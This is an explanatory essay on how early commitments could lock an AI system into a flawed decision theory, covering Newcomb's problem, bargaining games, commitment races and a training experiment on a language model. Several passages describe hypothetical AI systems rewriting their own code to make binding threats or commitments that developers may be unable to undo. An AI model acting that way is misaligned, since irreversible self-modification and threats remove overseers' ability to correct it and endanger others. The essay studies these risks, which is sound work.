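# How early commitments could fix an AI system's decision theory before it reflects

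## What does it mean to lock in a way of making decisions?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses among options in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or an AI system. Rival decision theories agree about most everyday choices. They disagree when someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction, when the agent faces a copy of itself, or when two agents bargain and each tries to make the other give way.

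AI systems may face such cases more often than people do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an AI system dealing with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to guess what it will do. A system that handles these cases badly could lose a great deal to anyone who understands it. One hope is that a more capable version would notice and fix the fault. Philosophers use the word "reflection" for further thought and learning that could change which way of deciding an agent endorses. Lock-in is a state in which reflection no longer changes how the agent decides.

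### Newcomb's problem and three ways of deciding

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. You stand before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor examined you. If she predicted that you would take only the opaque box, she put the million in it. If she predicted that you would take both, she left it empty. Nothing you do now can change what the boxes contain. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which the predictor has been right 99 percent of the time.

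Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the highest expected value given that you perform it. People who take one box find it full 99 percent of the time, so they get $990,000 on average. People who take both have a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000 and a 99 percent chance of $1,000, so they get $11,000 on average. An agent following EDT therefore takes one box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The million is either there or it isn't, and taking the second box doesn't change that. If the chance that it is there is *p*, taking one box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so under CDT you should take both.

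Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses each theory as a single formula. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility (roughly, how well things go by the agent's own standards) in the cases where the agent does *a*. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* and left alone everything the act does not cause. The act does not cause the predictor's forecast, so the link between forecast and act affects EDT's average but not CDT's.

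CDT's followers leave with less money, but its defenders don't see this as a flaw in the theory, because they think this predictor pays people for being irrational. They also point to a case where EDT seems to go wrong. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion in some people causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Under plain EDT, you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, even though abstaining wouldn't prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares think both theories fail in some cases, and they propose a third.

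Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus and argues firmly for taking two boxes. Neal also argues that ordinary statistical patterns in human behaviour would be enough to build a usefully accurate predictor, which answers the common objection that nobody could build one. With the sums above, EDT prefers one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. A nearly perfect predictor, however, would have to simulate your thoughts, and then you could not tell whether you were the person or the simulation. If you might be the simulation, your choice helps cause the box to be full, and Neal concludes that in this case even CDT recommends taking one box.

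Whether an AI system's decision theory is "flawed" depends partly on whom you ask, but people on both sides have reason to worry about lock-in. Someone who agrees with Neal should be as unhappy about an AI system permanently stuck with one-boxing as Yudkowsky and Soares would be about one stuck with two-boxing.

The third way of deciding needs a different example, which comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he pays you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have given him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains all this and asks for the $100. Paying now gets you nothing, so under both CDT and EDT, you should keep your money. Before the toss, though, the plan of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of −$100 plus half of $10,000), while the plan of refusing had an expected value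 of zero.

Updateless reasoning means following the plan that looked best before you learned your present situation, even if it now looks worse for you. An updateless agent pays the $100. Economists call the earlier standpoint *ex ante*. Dai (2009) first stated the idea as a decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Soares and Fallenstein explain it as choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, and then taking the action it assigns to what you actually observe. In Newcomb's problem the best policy is to take one box, because the predictor forecasts your policy. In most ordinary situations the best policy is to use your information in the usual way, so updateless reasoning leads to the same action as ordinary reasoning.

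Nesov left his readers to decide whether it is rational to pay, and many balked at the idea. It is hard to dispute, though, that CDT and EDT agents are inconsistent here. According to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, both refuse when asked to pay, yet both would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. An agent in that position has a motive to commit itself in advance.

### Two games about giving way

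Predictors are exotic, but the same structure turns up in ordinary conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each chooses whether to swerve or to dare. These are the payoffs, with yours first:

| | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **You dare** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If you are sure that the other driver will swerve, you should dare and collect +1. If you are sure that she will dare, you should swerve, since −1 beats −10. If you are unsure, daring has the higher expected payoff only when you put the chance of her daring below one in ten. A driver can therefore win by making the other certain that she will not swerve, at least if the other responds sensibly.

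The ultimatum game has the same feature with money on the table. One player proposes how to split $10. The other accepts, and both get their shares, or refuses, and both get nothing. Suppose that offers come in whole dollars and that the responder cares only about her own money. Offered $1, she does better to take it, and a proposer who knows this will offer $1 and keep $9. A responder who will certainly refuse anything under $5, and whom the proposer knows to be like that, gets $5. She does better through a willingness to do something that would hurt her if she ever had to do it. (She never does have to, so long as the proposer has read her correctly.)

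### Theory, procedure and disposition

The decision theory an agent professes can differ from the procedure it runs and from its decision-theoretic disposition. The theory it professes is the one it would defend if you asked. The procedure is whatever actually produces its choices, which might be an explicit calculation, a habit, or a trained neural network that contains nothing resembling CDT or EDT. Its disposition is how it tends to choose in cases that involve predictors, copies, threats or bargaining. For example, a chatbot could write a good essay in favour of EDT and still take both boxes when somebody hides Newcomb's problem in a purchasing task.

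Sjölander's formal models have separate variables for the decision theory an agent follows, its beliefs about the world and its act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the agent's disposition as a common cause of its act and the predictor's prediction. On this account, a committed two-boxer averages $11,000 because the predictor detects the agent's disposition before the agent chooses.

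Inferring an agent's theory from its conduct is risky. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* treats preferences as comparative judgements that people's choices may or may not reveal, because people also choose out of habit, on autopilot or by completing an earlier plan without thinking. The point carries over to machines. For lock-in, the disposition matters most, because other agents respond to it and it determines who gets the money. But the theory and the procedure matter too, since an agent will use them to judge whether its disposition needs changing.

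### Commitments, threats and self-modification

A commitment is a step that makes one's own later choice fixed or much harder to change. A student makes one when she gives her phone to a friend until her exam is over. Andreou describes commitment as treating certain options as "off the table", which raises a puzzle. If you prefer the option you are committing to, the commitment looks redundant, and if you don't, it looks irrational. She answers that some benefits are available only to people who can commit to an option they would rather not take. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver benefits from being unable to swerve if the other driver knows it, because the other driver then has a reason to swerve.

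In a game of chicken, a driver's commitment not to swerve affects the other driver only if he knows about it. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to believe the agent will carry it out. A house buyer who pays a deposit that she loses if she backs out gives the seller such a reason. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes on deterrence, lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reduce your own freedom of action, change your future payoffs, or manipulate risk. The deposit changes the buyer's payoffs. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the oncoming car reduces her freedom of action, because she can no longer steer.

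A threat is a conditional pledge to do something the other side will dislike unless it complies. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents could safely ignore the threat because a toddler cannot make herself carry it out. Threats are often empty because carrying them out usually hurts whoever made them, so they become dangerous when the threatener can commit to following through.

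Self-modification is an agent changing its own makeup, such as its code, values or decision theory. People can do this in a weak form, as when a nail-biter trains herself until the urge is gone. Software could change itself far more directly and thoroughly. Kokotajlo points out that people find it hard to make lifelong vows at will, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI system could simply alter its code. But such a change is a commitment only to the extent that it is hard for the system or its developers to undo.

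Philosophers also ask whether an agent needs devices like these at all. Andreou contrasts precommitment devices, which make it impossible or very costly to abandon a plan, with resoluteness, a willingness to keep to the plan even when it conflicts with what you now prefer. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) opens with an example in which you plan to stream one episode of a show during your coffee break but, after watching it, would rather watch another. You could have an app cut you off, or you could just stop. If rational agents can be resolute, Andreou observes, they need devices only to make up for failures of resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) covers the wider family of problems in which each choice in a series looks fine by itself but the series as a whole serves you badly.

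The coin toss shows why this distinction matters. Nesov notes that if you had known of the offer in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which you would lose $1,000 for refusing to pay the $100. Even a CDT agent would then pay. But you hear of the offer only after the coin has landed, when it is too late for a contract, so only someone who keeps to plans she never had the chance to enforce will pay. Updateless reasoning resembles resoluteness in that it requires the agent to keep to the best earlier plan without any outside constraint. A purely resolute agent can still reconsider later, unlike someone bound by an unbreakable contract, so other people have less basis for believing her.

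### Two kinds of lock-in

An AI system can be locked into a disposition that it wants to change but can't. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist, and severely punish, anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly because each uses a different textbook formula for a fair division as its standard. Many years later they meet, each makes what it regards as a reasonable demand, and they find themselves "locked into all-out war". By then both may understand that the old rule was hasty, but they can no longer change it. Kokotajlo presents this outcome as bad enough to deserve more thought than it has had, though not as the likely one.

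In the other kind, the agent could change and sees no reason to. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player may cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, if both defect they get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Give the agent a chance to rewrite itself before the copying, and it will turn itself into a cooperator, because the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate as well. Give it the same chance just after the copying, and it will decline. The copy is now a separate machine, and whatever the copy does, defecting pays 1 more. Both agents reason this way, both defect, and both get 1 where they could have had 2. Nothing prevents the change. The agent judges the proposal by the very standard that the proposal would replace, and by that standard it is a bad idea.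 (The rule that such an agent would adopt if it got its chance in time has a name of its own, Son-of-CDT.)

An agent may be locked in because it can't change its rule or because it doesn't want to, and the two conditions call for different remedies. An agent that regrets its rule but can't change it would benefit from a way out, such as an expiry date written into the rule or a developer who can reverse it. A way out wouldn't help an agent that doesn't want to change, so correction would have to come from outside, or from an argument that the agent can recognise as good by its existing standards. The first condition can also turn into the second, because a system that rewrites its values along with its rules may eventually stop wanting to go back.

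An agent with an excellent way of deciding would also see no reason to change it, so contentment is not evidence of error, either. Neal would say that a two-boxer who has thought the matter through has nothing to correct. Some dispositions are worth locking in. The responder who cannot be talked into accepting $1, for example, is better off for it. The danger is locking in a disposition before the agent has thought hard enough to tell whether it is worth keeping.

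The worry with AI is that a system may become able to bind or rewrite itself before it has thought carefully about predictors, threats and bargaining. It may also have a reason to do so early, because agents can gain by committing before their rivals do, a situation known as a commitment race. If the decision theory it locked in were flawed, the system would later be unable to correct the flaw, or would no longer see it as one, even after becoming wiser.

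## Why might a capable AI be expected to correct a flawed decision theory by itself?

An AI system that improves itself would presumably examine all of its parts, speeding up slow code, replacing poor forecasting methods and dropping rules of thumb that were no longer useful. Early writers on self-improving AI expected later versions to remove the many faults of the first, and a bad decision theory looks like one more fault. Human researchers have already noticed that agents using some decision theories lose money to predictors and invite blackmail. A system that reasons better than those researchers should notice this too, so it may seem unnecessary to get decision theory right in advance.

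Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A flawed decision theory causes losses, as judged by the agent's own goals.
2. The agent notices the losses and traces them to its way of deciding.
3. The agent can change its way of deciding, and wants to.
4. The agent makes the change before it does anything irreversible.

If all four are true, the flaw hurts the agent for a while and then goes away. On the capability-like account, good decision theory comes with general competence, because flaws hurt the agent and the agent fixes them. On the rival value-like account, equally capable agents can settle on different decision theories, just as they can have different goals.

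The worry about lock-in is that the last premise may be false. Even if a capable AI is certain to see eventually what is wrong with its decision theory, it may do so only after it has made a binding threat or rewritten its own code. If any of the other premises is false, more time to reflect won't help.

### Whether a flaw costs the agent anything

An agent can learn from a loss only if it sees the loss as evidence against its decision theory. One-boxers end up far richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and an agent that wants money might take this as a good reason to switch to one-boxing. A convinced two-boxer, however, blames the predictor for her smaller winnings and sees no fault in her theory.

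Sjölander's result shows that the comparison between CDT and EDT depends heavily on how theories are scored. One measure is the average utility that agents would get if an outside intervention gave them all a particular theory. By this measure, CDT does at least as well as EDT if the agents have a correct model of the population they belong to and their theory affects their utility only through the act it recommends. A rule that fits the act to each individual does better still. Sjölander's example of breaking the second condition is a theory that makes its followers so introspective that they become unhappy. A predictor who detects an agent's theory and fills the boxes accordingly would also break it, because the theory would then affect the agent's winnings before the agent acted. The result therefore covers cases like the smoking lesion, but not the predictors that make people suspect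 CDT of being flawed.

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* (2024) that good performance gives very little guidance on which decision theory to follow. They say that a very wide range of decisions counts as "winning" on some readings of the word, while other readings replace the agent's own goals with a new objective. No theory wins everywhere, because for any theory you can invent a predictor who punishes exactly the people who follow it.

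The argument that a capable AI would correct a flawed decision theory by itself is stronger for threats and bargaining than for Newcomb's problem, because losses in bargaining are harder to explain away. Two AI systems that make incompatible demands and end up in a ruinous war have both lost by almost any standard, and a responder who always accepts $1 out of $10 can see that tougher responders get more.

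### Learning from experience

Trial and error may fail to remove a flaw even when the flaw causes real losses. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that brought high rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021) proved that a learner that estimates how much reward each action brings can only settle on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is the best one available given that the learner has that policy.

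One-boxing fails this test. Suppose that a learner nearly always takes one box, and that a predictor who forecasts from its policy nearly always fills the opaque box. The learner occasionally tries taking both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Taking both looks better than taking one, so the learner does it more often, and the predictor starts to leave the opaque box empty. Taking both boxes now pays only $1,000, but taking one pays nothing, so taking both still looks better. The learner ends up much poorer, although every comparison it made was accurate. Bell and colleagues also showed that in some environments a learner of this kind can't reach any optimal policy, and that in others it normally never settles on a policy.

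*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports a similar drift in Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, after training on games against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. In one version, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to keep the standard price or cut it.

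For each of 32 prompts, the researchers collected 16 answers at every step of training and graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. Training strengthened the answers that beat the group's average and weakened the rest. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator averages about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07, so training pushes Kimi towards defecting. But the group would average 1 if every answer cooperated and 0 if every answer defected.

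After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On 24 of 130 benchmark questions about attitudes to decision theory, its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it changed the other way.

The researchers designed this training to produce the effect as easily as possible. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games this close to a prisoner's dilemma between twins, and they say that later training might easily override the effect. Even so, the experiment counts against the expectation that experience alone will correct a flawed decision theory. The feedback rewarded Kimi's answers for beating those of its copies, so it pushed Kimi towards the outcome that is worse for all of them.

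However, a capable system could also stop and think. The note includes one of Kimi's answers, from the first step of training, to the question about stalls at a fair. Kimi first argues for slashing the price because this earns more whatever the other stall does. It then considers that an identical copy reading the same sheet will probably reach the same conclusion, and it decides to hold the price. Kimi found the better outcome by reflecting, but the training signal was about to steer it away from that outcome.

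### Values or beliefs?

Would reflection lead all capable agents to the same decision theory? Beliefs about the world do tend to converge with evidence. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will come to agree if they watch enough tosses. Goals don't converge in this way, because an agent can learn more without changing what it wants. A poisoner who learns more chemistry, for example, gets better at poisoning people but doesn't thereby lose the desire to do it.

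People who think that decision theory is more like a value point out that agents use their current theory to judge any replacement, so different starting points lead to different end points. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a rogue researcher who has a copy of an AI system's original source code. He can deploy a virus and demand payment, and he will do so only if he predicts that the system will give in. The system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. Agents that would take this chance do better, because the researcher can predict this from the original code and leaves them alone. But a CDT agent doesn't take it, because the researcher already has the original code and rewriting itself now can't change his copy. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that intelligent agents have reasons to get better at hitting their current target, but don't by default change the target.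 They think EDT has a similar problem.

Others strongly expect greater intelligence to lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. Even a CDT agent will do so if it can rewrite itself before it is copied. The reply is that it still wouldn't cooperate with a twin that already exists beyond its reach, whereas an EDT agent might.

There is also a position in between, which is that agents' decision theories would converge a great deal, but only under certain conditions. Beliefs are like this too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

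P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Someone who updates by Bayes' rule and gives a hypothesis zero probability at the start will never come to believe it, whatever the evidence. Two people who see the same evidence will tend to agree in the long run if neither ruled out the truth at the start. Decision theories might likewise fall into classes, with agents in the same class eventually reaching the same theory. All the minds anyone will actually build may belong to a single class, but this is a guess that hardly anyone has studied. Values aren't entirely fixed either. Human values are vague, and people need a lot of reasoning to turn them into definite preferences, so their beliefs and decision theory help shape what they end up wanting.

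The middle position seems the most plausible of the three. It leaves a good deal to the people who build AI systems, because how they build a system affects which class it starts in. It also gives some comfort, since today's systems are not pure followers of any theory. When a benchmark question asked Kimi, before the special training, whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT, it chose CDT in 118 of 997 samples. A system with such mixed inclinations may be open to a good argument that a strict CDT agent would reject. (It may be open to bad arguments as well.)

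People who test AI systems have to draw this line between competence and attitude in practice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a set of decision theory questions that includes both kinds. One capability question asks whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, should buy a sleep mask and wear it. Answering it requires understanding the set-up. An attitude question asks whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself, which CDT and EDT disagree about. But the line is blurry, because the set also includes an attitude question that most people would say has a plain answer. It describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and waking up late, and asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks.

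Even if reflection leads everyone to one theory, it is unclear which theory that would be, or whether anyone has properly stated it. Some current models favour functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. An agent following FDT chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they favoured, each picked FDT 100 times out of 100. That looks like convergence, but the two models probably learned from much of the same text.

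jessicata (2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that nobody can adequately formalise functional decision theory (FDT). FDT needs an answer to questions such as "what would follow if this program returned 'two boxes'?" when the program in fact returns "one box". What a program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing otherwise introduces a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, called answering such questions perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. They described the difficulty as technical, whereas jessicata thinks the questions have no well-defined answer. If jessicata is right, an AI system that decides to switch to FDT would still have to work out what the theory says.

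### Questions without an answer key

AI systems have improved fastest on tasks where someone can check the result, such as writing code that can be tested or proofs that a proof checker can verify. Decision theory has no such check, and skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to it.

Suppose two copies of an AI system that excels at everything with objective feedback are discussing whether to cooperate with a distant AI they will never meet. The first says that its principles of reasoning are good because they have produced accurate forecasts in many different situations. The second replies that a forecast can be scored once the event has happened, but no event will ever show whether this decision was a mistake, because the rival theories disagree about which decisions count as mistakes. The first suggests consulting what their human developers believed and improving on it. But then they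 have to decide what counts as an improvement, and they face the same problem again.

If this is right, people can't simply leave such questions to later systems. The first AI system they trust with these questions will start from some set of attitudes, which will shape how it and its successors think. Its developers could easily miss a problem with those attitudes, because a system that means well and answers correctly wherever they can check could still have flawed attitudes toward questions whose answers they can't check.

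The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) raises a similar doubt about bargaining, specifically about arrangements that make conflict less harmful for everyone involved. The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use such arrangements by default, which supports the optimistic view. But it isn't sure that general progress in capabilities will bring careful reasoning about new ways to bargain, and it fears that AI systems or the people supervising them might mistakenly rule out the arrangements beforehand. Its researchers' informal impression was that the models they used in early 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with plenty of background material. Models have improved since.

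The same agenda states flatly that AI systems' attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting", crediting the point to Cooper and colleagues without arguing for it. It then asks how the choices of future systems might depend on the attitudes of earlier systems and people, even if nobody has locked those attitudes in. The claim that these attitudes aren't self-correcting seems too strong, because the arguments above show only that correction is unreliable, not that it won't happen. People have made progress on decision theory by argument, without any answer key. They invented Newcomb's problem, found cases that count against each theory and came up with new theories. A better reasoner could presumably go further, though the human debate is still unsettled.

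### Doing the philosophy first

One version of the hope is that an AI system will correct its decision theory through philosophy rather than by learning from losses. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) uses CDT to judge any change to its decision theory, whereas a philosopher treats the correctness of CDT as an open question. On this view, an AI system should approach decision theory as a philosopher does. It should also apply its superhuman thinking to philosophy before anything else, because any theory that humans give it may have flaws that other agents can exploit.

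Sceptics doubt that anyone could build an AI system and know that it would correct a flawed decision theory well. Philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure leads to the right answer, and people who had such a procedure could probably have found the answer themselves. This objection has some force, but people sometimes make philosophical progress without being able to write down how, and an AI system might learn the skill from their example. A more modest safeguard is to build systems that avoid acting on any decision theory that humans might reject after more thought, and that help people solve the problem.

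Even people who favour leaving the philosophy to AI worry that it would do the philosophy badly. They worry less that it would choose plain CDT than that it would make a subtle error, such as simulating another agent for too long. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have to split $10, and A habitually simulates B in full before making an offer. If B knows this, it can gain by committing to refuse anything under $9. A will discover the commitment in its simulation and offer $9, since $1 is better than nothing. If A had been known to stop thinking earlier, B would have had no reason to make the commitment. A made its mistake while it was still thinking, by finding out too much about B before settling its own position.

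Early commitments pose the least danger if one AI system is far ahead of all the others, because it has time to reflect before committing. Some people argue that such a system could prevent any serious rival from ever appearing, so its decision theory would hardly matter. Others reply that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would pass its weakness on to whatever it built next. When several systems of similar ability interact, a system that stops to think gives the others time to commit first.

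## Why would an agent commit itself before thinking carefully?

An agent can gain by committing before its rivals do, because giving up some of its own options sometimes helps in bargaining. Economists have understood this since the 1950s.

### Winning by tying your own hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asks how a buyer could get a house for $16,000 when the seller knows the buyer values it at $20,000. Announcing that he won't go higher isn't convincing, because he would. But suppose he makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he won't pay it, and the seller can see that. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, and doesn't refuse out of spite, the buyer gets his price. The bet helps the buyer even though it only makes some of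 his options worse.

Schelling then imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. The buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart" and gets that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Each side needs to know roughly what the other would settle for, but the only other bargaining skill that matters is speaking first.

Schelling finds it remarkable that persons and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. Most of the devices they use instead are unreliable, and often neither side is sure how firm they are. Union leaders, for example, may persuade their members before a wage negotiation that the company can easily pay $2 an hour. If the leaders then accept less, they may lose their jobs, and the company knows it. A government can send negotiators whose powers are fixed by a law that the legislature won't meet in time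 to change.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir from 1993, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him as a graduate student, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it at work. The idea had an obvious use in the Cold War. When Schelling began writing about bargaining in the mid-1950s, American policy discussions centered on how the United States could demonstrate its commitment to the "free world", according to Fontaine, who has studied the history of Schelling's work.

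The Soviet Union later automated part of such a commitment. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the case as a warning. A threat of retaliation is more believable if nobody can call it off, but that also makes it hard to stop if it is triggered by mistake.

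### From a tactic to a race

Kokotajlo raised this tactic as a concern about AI in *The Commitment Races problem*. His argument is about agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, which he calls consequentialists, in a narrower sense than philosophers usually give the word. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, even if someone created them out of malice. Agents that follow CDT fit this description, and agents that follow EDT fit it in most bargaining situations.

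Suppose a rival credibly threatens to destroy $100 of your property unless you hand over $60. If you look only at consequences from here on, you pay, because losing $60 is better than losing $100. It makes no difference that the rival created this choice to rob you. Kokotajlo calls agents that reason this way cowards. They are also bullies, because they would make the same threat to gain $60 if they expected you to pay and not retaliate.

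You could have protected yourself by visibly binding yourself never to pay. The rival would then expect only the trouble of carrying out its threat, and if it also looks only at consequences, it would leave you alone. But you have to do this before the rival binds itself to carry out the threat. If you do it afterwards, you lose the $100. Attackers and defenders therefore have the same reason to hurry, and among agents like these, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

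In ordinary life, consequentialists can have reason to resist threats. Kokotajlo says that even a consequentialist child won't hand over her lunch money if doing so will bring the bully back tomorrow. He thinks this protection fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little. People also have motives that his consequentialists lack. During a board game, a friend announced that he was committing himself to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo refused to give in, although giving in might have improved his chances in that game.

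An agent knows least at the start, and would make a better commitment after learning more about the world, game theory and its rivals. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or taking the larger share, which ends the game. Both do well if they pass many times, but each would rather take the money one turn before the other does. A player who reasons backward from the last turn concludes that she should take it immediately, while the pot is still tiny. Similarly, the agents in a commitment race would all benefit from more time to learn, but each has a reason to commit before the others do.

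An agent in this hurry could commit to much more than a price, since changing its own decision theory can be a commitment too. Kokotajlo expects consequentialists to be strongly drawn to updateless reasoning, which he describes as making many commitments at once. He resolved to be updateless himself soon after learning of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

### Why "first" doesn't mean earlier by the clock

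The idea of committing first uses time only as a metaphor. According to Kokotajlo, each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at any point it gives way to the commitments it has learned of so far.

Suppose one driver throws away her steering wheel at noon and the other, who hasn't heard what she did, throws his away at one o'clock. They crash, because her commitment had no influence on him even though it came first. Now suppose neither has done anything yet, but he studies her closely and works out that she is certain to throw her wheel away. He has already lost, because he knows he will have to swerve. The AI system that simulated its opponent in full and then had to offer $9 out of $10 lost in the same way.

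An agent can weaken its own position by thinking about its rivals, but not by thinking about a subject like chemistry. A commitment race therefore works against reflection in particular, and a faster mind doesn't automatically escape it, because it also reaches the discouraging facts about its rivals sooner.

Schelling noticed that being unable to receive messages can be a similar advantage, since no announcement can make the person who can't be reached back down. This works only if the other side knows he can't be reached. If she believes that he can hear her, she may commit herself, expecting him to yield, and then neither will back down. A commitment likewise has only drawbacks if the other side never learns of it.

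### What a hasty guess costs

The game of Chicken shows how much damage a hurried decision can do. The payoffs are again 1 for winning, −1 for swerving alone, −10 for a crash and 0 if both swerve. Suppose each driver also has a lever that permanently locks the steering, and it takes a moment for either driver to see whether the other has pulled theirs. Let *q* be the chance that the other driver pulls her lever before either of you can see what the other has done.

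If you pull your lever now, there is a chance of 1 − *q* that she hasn't pulled hers. She then sees what you have done and swerves, and you get 1. There is a chance of *q* that she has pulled it too, and you get −10. On average you get:

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−10) = 1 − 11*q*

If you wait, there is a chance of *q* that she locks her steering and you have to swerve, for −1. Otherwise the two of you can still negotiate. Assume that an open negotiation is worth 0 to you, because neither side has an edge. On average you get:

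*q* × (−1) + (1 − *q*) × 0 = −*q*

Committing is better whenever 1 − 11*q* is greater than −*q*, which means whenever *q* is below 10 percent. Suppose you make a quick guess of 5 percent, but the true figure is 50 percent:

| | What you expect at *q* = 5% | What you get on average at *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit now** | +0.45 | −4.5 |
| **Wait** | −0.05 | −0.5 |

You commit because you expect to gain, but you end up nine times worse off than if you had waited. You calculated correctly from a bad guess, which more thought about the other driver would probably have improved.

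But thinking takes time, and she may lock her steering while you do it. Whether the time is worth taking depends on how much you trust your guess. If you are certain that *q* is 5 percent, you see no point in checking. Suppose instead that you think there is a 90 percent chance that *q* is 5 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. Committing at once still has a slightly higher expected payoff than simply waiting (−0.045 against −0.095). If you could find out the true figure first, however, you would commit if it was 5 percent and wait if it was 50 percent, for an expected payoff of 0.355. But if she locks her steering while you are finding out, you get −1. If you treat this as a separate risk, thinking first is the better plan as long as its chance is below about 30 percent. So a modest agent would usually stop to think unless its rival was very quick, but an overconfident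 agent would not.

Two hasty drivers do even worse. If each guesses 5 percent, both pull the lever and are certain to crash. Each guess is wrong because the other driver made the same guess and pulled the lever too.

Drivers with accurate guesses lose much less. Suppose both are equally likely to commit and each knows the odds. The only stable arrangement is then for each to pull the lever one time in ten, because at that rate neither gains by pulling it more or less often. They crash one time in a hundred, and each loses 0.1 on average. That is worse than the 0 they would get if nobody had a lever, but the loss is small. Most of the harm in this example comes from misjudging the other driver, and hurrying is harmful because it makes misjudgement more likely.

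The danger of a crash also discourages people from committing. If the loss from a crash were 100 instead of 10, committing would be worthwhile only when *q* was below 1 percent. Schelling observed that when both sides see that they might commit simultaneously, that possibility deters them. An agent that understands how terrible a war would be needs to be very sure that its rival won't commit too before it risks one. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the agent having thought about how terrible the war would be.

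### Clashes that neither side sees coming

The levers do harm because, for a moment, neither driver can see the other. If every commitment were visible immediately, one driver would win, the other would swerve, and nobody would crash. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the related point that when players move in turn, there is less risk that both sides commit to clashing courses at the same time.

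The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems want the same resource, and each can build a successor that will demand 60 percent of it whatever happens. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may build the successor before either sees that the other has, and the two demands then add up to 120 percent. Suppose that a clash leaves both with nothing, that a system that waits and faces a 60 percent demand settles for 40 percent, and that two systems that both wait split the resource evenly. Building the successor then gives a larger expected share than waiting as long as the chance that the other system is doing the same is below 20 percent.

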